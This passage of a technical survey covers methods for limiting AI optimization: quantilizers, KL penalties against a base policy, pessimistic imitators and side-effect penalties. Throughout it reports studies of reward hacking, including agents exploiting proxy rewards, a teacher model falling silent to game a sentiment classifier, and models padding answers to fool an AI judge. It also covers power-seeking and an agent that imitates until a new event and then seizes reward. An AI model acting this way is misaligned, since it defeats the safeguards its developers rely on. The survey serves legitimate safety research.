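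|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did far better with two or four goals, but its results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile the agent picked. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so in theory each should average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The one-goal scores fall below 0.45 and differ by more than chance would explain, so the program evidently didn't follow the idealized rule closely.

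Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three games, each with a proxy reward that invites gaming:

- **Mountain Car:** The player must drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 runs.
- **Hopper:** A one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer recorded more than 3,700 runs in about four hours.
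- **Video Pinball:** The proxy is the game's score, but the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The data were 380 runs by human players.

Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the runs by the proxy and training a network to imitate the top fraction $q$, with $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey also trained agents to maximize the proxy, and in all three games they earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

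The quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game, but only the hopper quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did substantially better than an imitator trained on all the runs. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, including in pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball runs is about four runs. The guarantee also assumes exact sampling, which a network trained on a few examples only approximates.

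### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probability of every action a careful person might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* instead proposes sampling from a conditioned generative model, such as a language model prompted to continue as a capable and well-meaning person would. The model's learned distribution may contain errors, which can matter most among the rare samples that a quantilizer with a small $q$ selects.

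Even a perfect copy of human behavior would limit what a quantilizer can safely do. Suppose the utility function ranks successful actions above all others. For the agent to succeed every time, $q$ can be no larger than the trusted distribution's own chance of success, so the bound becomes

$$P(\text{catastrophe})\le\frac{P_0(\text{catastrophe})}{P_0(\text{success})}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the trusted distribution. If people succeed once in 100 tries and cause a catastrophe once in a million, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. If they succeed only once in a million tries, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people sometimes do well, and least useful for those that people have almost no chance of doing, which may be the tasks for which developers most want advanced AI.

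### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Picking the best of 1,000 samples takes about 10 bits, because 10 bits are enough to identify the sample. In general, a quantilizer applies about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, or 20 bits when $q$ is one in a million. One objection is that a quantilizer is therefore no safer than a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about that many bits.

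A quantilizer and an optimizer limited to plans with short descriptions can each roughly match the other. To match a quantilizer, the optimizer can use a fixed pseudorandom list of samples from the trusted distribution. If the list is a few times $1/q$ entries long, at least one entry will almost certainly fall in the top fraction $q$. The optimizer needs only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to name that entry, plus a constant number of bits to specify the list. To match the optimizer, the quantilizer needs a trusted distribution that makes plans with short descriptions fairly likely. The optimizer's best $n$-bit plan then has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, so a quantilizer with $q$ near that value does at least as well. If 20 bits are enough to specify a dangerous computer program, a quantilizer with $q$ near $2^{-20}$ might run it.

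The argument is a good reason not to treat a tiny $q$ as safe, but it doesn't show that the two designs are equally dangerous, because it compares their estimated utility and not their hidden costs. A short-output optimizer can choose with certainty a plan that people would almost never follow, while a quantilizer can multiply a plan's probability by at most $1/q$. Human behavior also need not favor plans with short descriptions. The constant matters too, because 20 extra bits change both $q$ and the cost bound by a factor of about a million.

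### Power-seeking without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, challenge the idea that an agent is safe because it doesn't maximize. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives a function that favors staying alive, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. Most utility functions therefore lead a maximizer to survive and keep its options open, which is what Turner and Tadepalli mean by seeking power.

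They prove that this tendency appears in any "retargetable" decision rule, not only in maximizers. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Even picking one of the three outcomes at random leads to survival two times out of three.

Whether a quantilizer has this tendency depends on $q$ and on the trusted distribution. Suppose the trusted player dies 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time. At $q=0.01$, the quantilizer always gets the outcome it ranks highest, so most utility functions make it survive. At $q=0.5$, it reaches the fruits at most 4% of the time in total, whatever its utility function. A quantilizer with a moderate $q$ therefore rarely seizes resources if trusted people almost never do. MIRI similarly argues that an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold might build a maximizer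 to do its work, but a quantilizer is unlikely to if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. However, ordinary people do raise money, gain influence and hand work to powerful software, and a quantilizer may do these things more often than they do.

### The cost in performance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for limiting optimization. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy reward, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, however little information people provide, an agent with limited capability can improve on the status quo by pursuing some proxy. A designer would still have to find both that proxy and the right limit on capability.

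Limiting optimization also has a drawback. It is greatest for tasks beyond human ability, where a quantilizer must either use a tiny $q$ or fail often. It can be small for tasks that people often do well. In the example with padded answers, quantilizing at $q=0.1$ gave up most of the available score but produced nearly the best possible answers.

Quantilizers are also hard to build. In a discussion in the research group Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who had proposed training AIs to be risk-averse said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. An agent can imitate one by drawing many candidates and ranking them, but if $q$ is one in a million, it needs about a million draws for each decision. For long plans, it also needs a way to predict how each would turn out before acting. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids both problems, but it doesn't limit how much more likely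 an action can become than under the trusted distribution.

Such difficulties matter a lot to developers who want safety methods soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach. Because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, the approach focuses on methods that developers can easily add to existing training. They note that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Their main defenses against misaligned AI include better oversight, monitoring and access control.

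### Aiming for enough

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) offers a later alternative that needs no trusted distribution. The agent gets a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and keeps its expected totals within that set. For example, a user could ask for 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

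The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which totals are still achievable after each action. It then chooses probabilities for its actions so that the expected final totals stay acceptable, and repeats the calculation after seeing what happens. Usually many policies meet the aspiration, so the agent can favor more cautious actions.

A quantilizer limits even harms that nobody has thought to measure, whereas an aspiration limits only the quantities it covers. Protection against other harms then depends on the extra safety rules, which are heuristics. The agent can also meet an aspiration on average without ever delivering what the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to buy 10 apples could buy 20 half the time and none the rest of the time, for an average of 10.

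## Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

A quantilizer's limit on harm is only as good as the distribution it samples from. Language-model developers face the same problem, because the base policy that anchors their training is a network that has learned to predict what people write, rather than a trusted person. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference undermines the usual safeguard of keeping the trained policy close to the base policy, and that more training data would hardly help.

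### What a KL limit rules out

The usual safeguard is a penalty or a cap on the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

This divergence measures how much evidence, on average, an action chosen by the new policy $\pi$ gives that it came from $\pi$ rather than from the base policy $\beta$. If $\pi$ sometimes takes an action that $\beta$ never takes, the divergence is infinite, so any finite budget on the divergence prevents $\pi$ from taking that action.

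Total variation distance lacks this property. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. An agent with a total variation limit of 1% could therefore assign 1% probability to something the base policy would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, which is the behavior the limit was meant to prevent.

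A KL limit gives weaker protection against actions that are rare but not impossible under the base policy. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a one-in-22,026 event certain, since $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$. It can make a one-in-a-billion event happen about 52% of the time, and a one-in-a-trillion event about 39% of the time. A quantilizer with $q=1/22{,}026$ also has a KL divergence of 10 nats from its base policy, but it can multiply an event's probability by at most $1/q$. The one-in-a-billion event therefore stays below one in 45,000.

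### Close to the imitator, far from the person

KL divergence also allows two policies to each be very close to a third but infinitely far from each other. This can't happen with ordinary distances. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other.

Suppose a careful assistant never wires money to strangers, and an imitator of that assistant does so 1% of the time. The divergence of the assistant from the imitator is $-\log 0.99\approx0.01$ nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the assistant. If the agent were allowed a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, it could wire money every time.

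Ordinary training is likely to produce a predictive model that puts a little probability on things the trusted person would never do. Training minimizes the divergence of the person's behavior from the model's predictions, which heavily penalizes the model for missing things the person does but barely penalizes it for this error.

### Why new situations are cheap to exploit

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator that makes the best possible use of its data. The imitator considers every computer program that could describe how the trusted person acts. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, would need unlimited computing power.

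Suppose a bookkeeper has worked for 30 years without stealing, and nobody has ever left the vault open. One hypothesis is that the bookkeeper is honest. Another is that the bookkeeper acts honestly until the vault is first left open, and then takes everything. The second takes a few more words to state, so it starts with less weight. But both predict the same behavior while the vault is shut, so 30 years of records can't change their relative weights.

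The proof applies this to any event $E$ that has never happened before:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that copies it until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows that.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. These describe the event, the reward and the target value, plus a fixed amount of code. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
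3. Both programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.
4. Adding up over all programs, the ones that switch hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ happens.

The imitator $\xi$ must then give any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ gives it, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\log2\approx0.69\,\Delta$$

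The theorem as printed divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound. With multiplication, if $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the agent can pursue reward almost perfectly for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitation by at most 69 nats in total, or about 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events to happen for the first time, and some always remain. For example, reaching step 10 million is a new event, and so is reaching step 100 million. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait for such an event by imitating the base policy, which adds no divergence from it. The number of bits needed to describe the target value can depend on the length of the history,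 but it need only grow with the logarithm of that length.

The theorem shows that an agent can get near-optimal reward while staying close to the imitation. The argument that this is harmful also assumes that the reward is flawed enough for near-maximal scores to be dangerous, and that the agent is capable enough to find a strategy that achieves them. For example, the surest way to a permanently high reward might be to seize control of the reward signal. Imitation alone may be much safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the same researchers, rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. An imitator that gives a disaster a probability of $2^{-100}$ will almost never cause it, but an optimizer can seek it out if it yields high reward.

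### The teacher that stopped talking

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a similar problem appears in practice. They used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the student in a written conversation and as the base policy for an agent playing the teacher. The agent's reward for each student reply was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the reply was.

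At first they applied a fixed penalty per nat, as developers usually do. They couldn't find a workable setting, because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. So they built a network that could not exceed a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Ten nats is about 0.04 per token.

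With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier scored each one at a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many more of them fit into a conversation. For example, if a warm exchange took 40 tokens and scored 1 point, six would fit, for a total of 6 points, while 42 silent exchanges of six tokens each would total 21. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence but couldn't guarantee it every time.

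Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. In the proof, too, the divergence comes from a single switch to a simple behavior. When conversations were twice as long but the total divergence budget stayed the same, silence was about as common with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance against such behavior in a long conversation.

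GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or 10-nat teacher | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model or 20-nat teacher | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the 10-nat teacher was much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If it always fell silent and were within 10 nats of the real conversations behind Mixtral's training, at least one in 22,000 of those conversations would have to include a teacher who did the same. They find it implausible that so many teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." This is a judgment, since nobody counted the conversations. The argument also applies strictly only if nearly all the agent's conversations contain such silences,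 because a behavior that appears in half of them adds far fewer nats to the distance.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to steer an imitator into silence, which is a simple, unhelpful behavior. But silence would be simple whatever the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that near-optimal strategies are simple because they are optimal, which the theorem requires. The agent also didn't wait for a new event and then switch to a clever plan. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak for that.

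### Base policies that are too sure

A learned base policy can also have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted a bell curve over possible movements. The curve should have been wide in situations the experts had never visited, but it became extremely narrow.

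When the base policy's curve is that narrow, the KL penalty becomes very large. If the agent's preferred movement differs from the imitator's by 0.1, the difference adds 0.005 nats to the penalty when the imitator's standard deviation is 1, but 50 nats when it is 0.01. The agent then has to follow the imitator's predictions where they are least reliable, and learning becomes slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the agents learned much better.

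Their fix helps learning but adds the kind of uncertainty that Cohen and colleagues' agent exploits. A base policy that spreads its probability widely in new situations gives an optimizer many options, while a narrower one may keep the agent close to a bad guess. Neither policy has a way to signal that it can't predict what the trusted person would do.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does signal this. It ranks its models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it:

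$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\in\text{kept models}}\nu(a)$$

These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the probability left over. Suppose it has two equally likely models of an office assistant:

| | Reply | Wait | Delete the files | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
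| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities its models assign, so an optimizer could delete the files every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats. If the imitator used the minimum probability instead, the divergence would be infinite.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the base policy. If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is among the kept models, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

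$$\nu_\alpha(a)\le\mu(a)\ \text{for every }a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real person. If the person would never do something, the agent won't do it either. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

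The uncertainty set here contains models of a person, the demonstrator, and the fallback is to defer to that person. The guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator started with. If that model has prior weight $w$, it stays in the kept set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1% of $w$ gives 99% confidence, but the designer has to guess $w$, and the 2021 paper gives no general advice on how to do so.

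Smaller values of $\alpha$ keep more models and lead to more questions. If the kept models agree on nothing, every minimum is 0 and the imitator does nothing but ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the chance of asking, $\theta_t$ at step $t$, eventually falls toward zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $w=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, the limit is about $5\times10^{19}$, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait.

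The imitator did far better in a toy problem, where it had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made about 487 queries per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit.

Nobody has built such an imitator for language. The full version has to compare every program that might describe the demonstrator. Restricting it to fast programs makes it computable in principle, but still leaves far too many to check. An ensemble of trained models is the obvious substitute, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) says that pessimistic agents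 need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty, and develops a faster kind of Gaussian process for this purpose.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have tried some of the steps toward it. The paper concedes much of this, expressing hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but offering no route to the best possible performance.

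### When reward errors have heavy tails

KL limits can fail even when the base policy is perfect. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Personal wealth is an example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base policy's reward scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

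Suppose the chance that an answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1, which makes the average score 2. The agent picks a high threshold and raises the chance of beating it to $10/t$, leaving its behavior otherwise the same:

| Threshold | Chance before | Chance after | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 22 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001% | 22 | 0.00015 |

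The agent gains 20 points either way, but the higher threshold incurs a penalty about 500 times smaller. If the extreme scores are errors, the agent is really no better than the base policy, because it behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time. Quantilizers have the same problem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, including errors that are independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that if only answers above a score cutoff are kept, their average true value approaches the base policy's average as the cutoff rises.

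Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty increases true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

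These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors in that study were not independent of quality, and that the features it overrated also made answers worse. Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

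### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

Chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare events common much more heavily than KL divergence does, and it is about 100 in both rows of the table above. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it in place of KL divergence and applies it to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions.

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to large changes in the situation it faces. In one simulation, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time keeps its actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

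Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. Let $g$ be how much the new policy raises the proxy, and $\chi^2$ its divergence from the base policy over situations and actions. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward rises by at least

$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

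With $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and $g=0.9$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.38. They tested the idea in five environments, and these are the median true rewards (higher is better):

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
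| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

For the chatbot, limiting situations and limiting actions are equivalent because each conversation is a single prompt and answer. The largest gain was in the insulin task, where the usual KL penalty did no better than the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do.

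Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned the same assumption into an explicit worst case. They let an adversary choose any reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and derived a sharper guarantee:

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

In the example above, it gives 0.46 instead of 0.38. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that agents trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the base policy never reached, where the penalty should have been infinite. The method estimates the divergence with a second network, which had too little training to detect these situations. More training reduced these visits, but in two environments the network flagged none, perhaps because it couldn't detect rare cases.

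A stricter penalty also blocks more good behavior. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports tests of KL and chi-squared penalties when the best policy was far from the reference policy. Often, any penalty strong enough to stop the agent from exploiting its reward also stopped it from improving.

### Dropping the constraint

Some developers have stopped using KL penalties when they train models on problems with checkable answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what this does on grade-school math problems. They trained small models with rewards from either a fixed rule or another language model acting as judge, and measured how many test problems the models solved:

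| | 0.5-billion model, fixed rule | 1.5-billion model, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered the score when the reward was reliable. When the reward came from a judge the model could exploit, training without the penalty failed badly. In a similar run with the smaller model, the answers filled with stray brackets and formatting tags that raised the judge's scores.

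Gradient regularization steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if the model's weights changed slightly, on the theory that a narrow peak in the reward is probably an error. It does not keep the model near its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could make things worse if the reward is wrong across a broad, flat region, though they saw no case of this.

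## Avoiding side effects when human values are unknown

Quantilizers and KL limits need a trusted policy for the agent to stay near. Designers who lack one usually write a reward for the task and leave out most of what they care about, because nobody can list everything a cleaning robot should avoid damaging. Researchers call such damage a negative side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) limits the term to damage that would still occur if the agent followed the best policy for its reward, so better training on that reward can't prevent it.

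### A reward that left out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The area she has in mind contains no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava if it later encounters some.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r^*$. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behavior in the area she had in mind:

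$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*]\big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the behavior that $\tilde r$ produces in that area, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate true reward. Candidates that differ only in how they reward lava make Alice's choice equally likely, so the robot can't tell them apart.

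Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. The robot can take 4 steps through a lava tile or 8 steps around it. Three candidates, all equally likely, put the lava tile at −20, 0 or +20:

| | Lava −20 | Lava 0 | Lava +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | −4 | 16 | 36 | 16 | −4 |
| Around | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that maximizes its expected reward drives through lava. Their robot instead samples candidate reward functions and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across them, so it goes around the lava.

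The test maps were 5% lava. The robot largely avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target.

Comparing worst cases across candidate reward functions also requires a common zero, as it did for ensembles of reward models. The choice of zero determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If every candidate assigns 0 to the starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If every candidate assigns 0 to the average conditions of the training area, the robot looks for familiar conditions. The second choice worked best in the paper's trials.

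This caution also keeps the robot away from good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In the table, if the strange tile is really worth +20, the robot scores 24 points less by going around it.

A second weakness is that the method depends on the written reward being accurate in the training area, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If that area had contained vases and Alice had forgotten to mention them, the robot would tend to conclude that she didn't mind broken ones.

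### Penalties for changing the world

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for changing its surroundings whether or not anyone has said that the change is bad. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward. The second compares the state the agent reaches, $s$, with a baseline state, $s'$. The designer has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure $d$ and the weight $\beta$.

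A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving those seconds by breaking the vase, but not the value of the omelette. A ban would rule out the omelette too.

An obvious deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

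$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states. $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same state, lower if getting to $y$ takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can't reach $y$ from $x$.

Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, and ignore everything else about it. The room then has eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four states reachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one state reachable and gives a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 would add less than 0.5 in total.

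Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale across environments.

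Turner and colleagues expect designers to notice mistakes in the reward and correct them. But a correction is useless if the agent has already smashed equipment it needs for the corrected goal. Because smashing equipment interferes with many goals, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their small test worlds, five random goals were enough for this to work.

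### A worst case over weights, an average over goals

Relative reachability averages over states and AUP averages over goals, so neither looks like a worst-case rule. Yet any penalty has an uncertainty set behind it, and here the set is easy to find. Write $C$ for the denominator in AUP. Then

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=\min_{|w_i|\le\lambda/C}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_i w_i\big(Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

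An imaginary adversary decides how much people care about each auxiliary goal and whether they want it helped or hindered, so AUP is pessimistic about whether each change is good or bad. But the adversary can't give any one goal a weight above $\lambda/C$, so the set of values it can choose from leaves out cases where people care mostly about a single goal.

Under Turner and colleagues' usual settings (30 auxiliary goals with equal values and $\lambda=0.67$), an action that ruins one goal and leaves the other 29 unaffected incurs a penalty of about 0.02. The penalty would be 0.67 if it depended only on the worst-affected goal. Relative reachability has the same limitation, and its weights can't be negative, so it doesn't account for the possibility that people want some state kept out of reach.

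Turner and colleagues did not use an explicit worst case because they doubted that designers could write down a reasonable set of possible rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later described the problem as a game in which the agent learns its true goal only after it has started acting. The agent solves the game by maximizing average performance over the plausible goals.

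### Asking about the changes that matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses an explicit worst case. The agent divides the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status it does not know. It treats every feature in the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

The agent may then ask the user one question covering at most $k$ features. Choosing the question by its worst outcome would be useless, because the worst outcome of any question is that the user forbids everything, and then all questions tie. Zhang and colleagues use regret instead:

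$$\min_{q}\;\max_{q',\,c}\;\big[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the set of features the user really would allow the agent to change, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best safe policy after the agent asks about $q$. For each question $q$, the agent finds the $c$ for which asking a different question would have increased this value the most.

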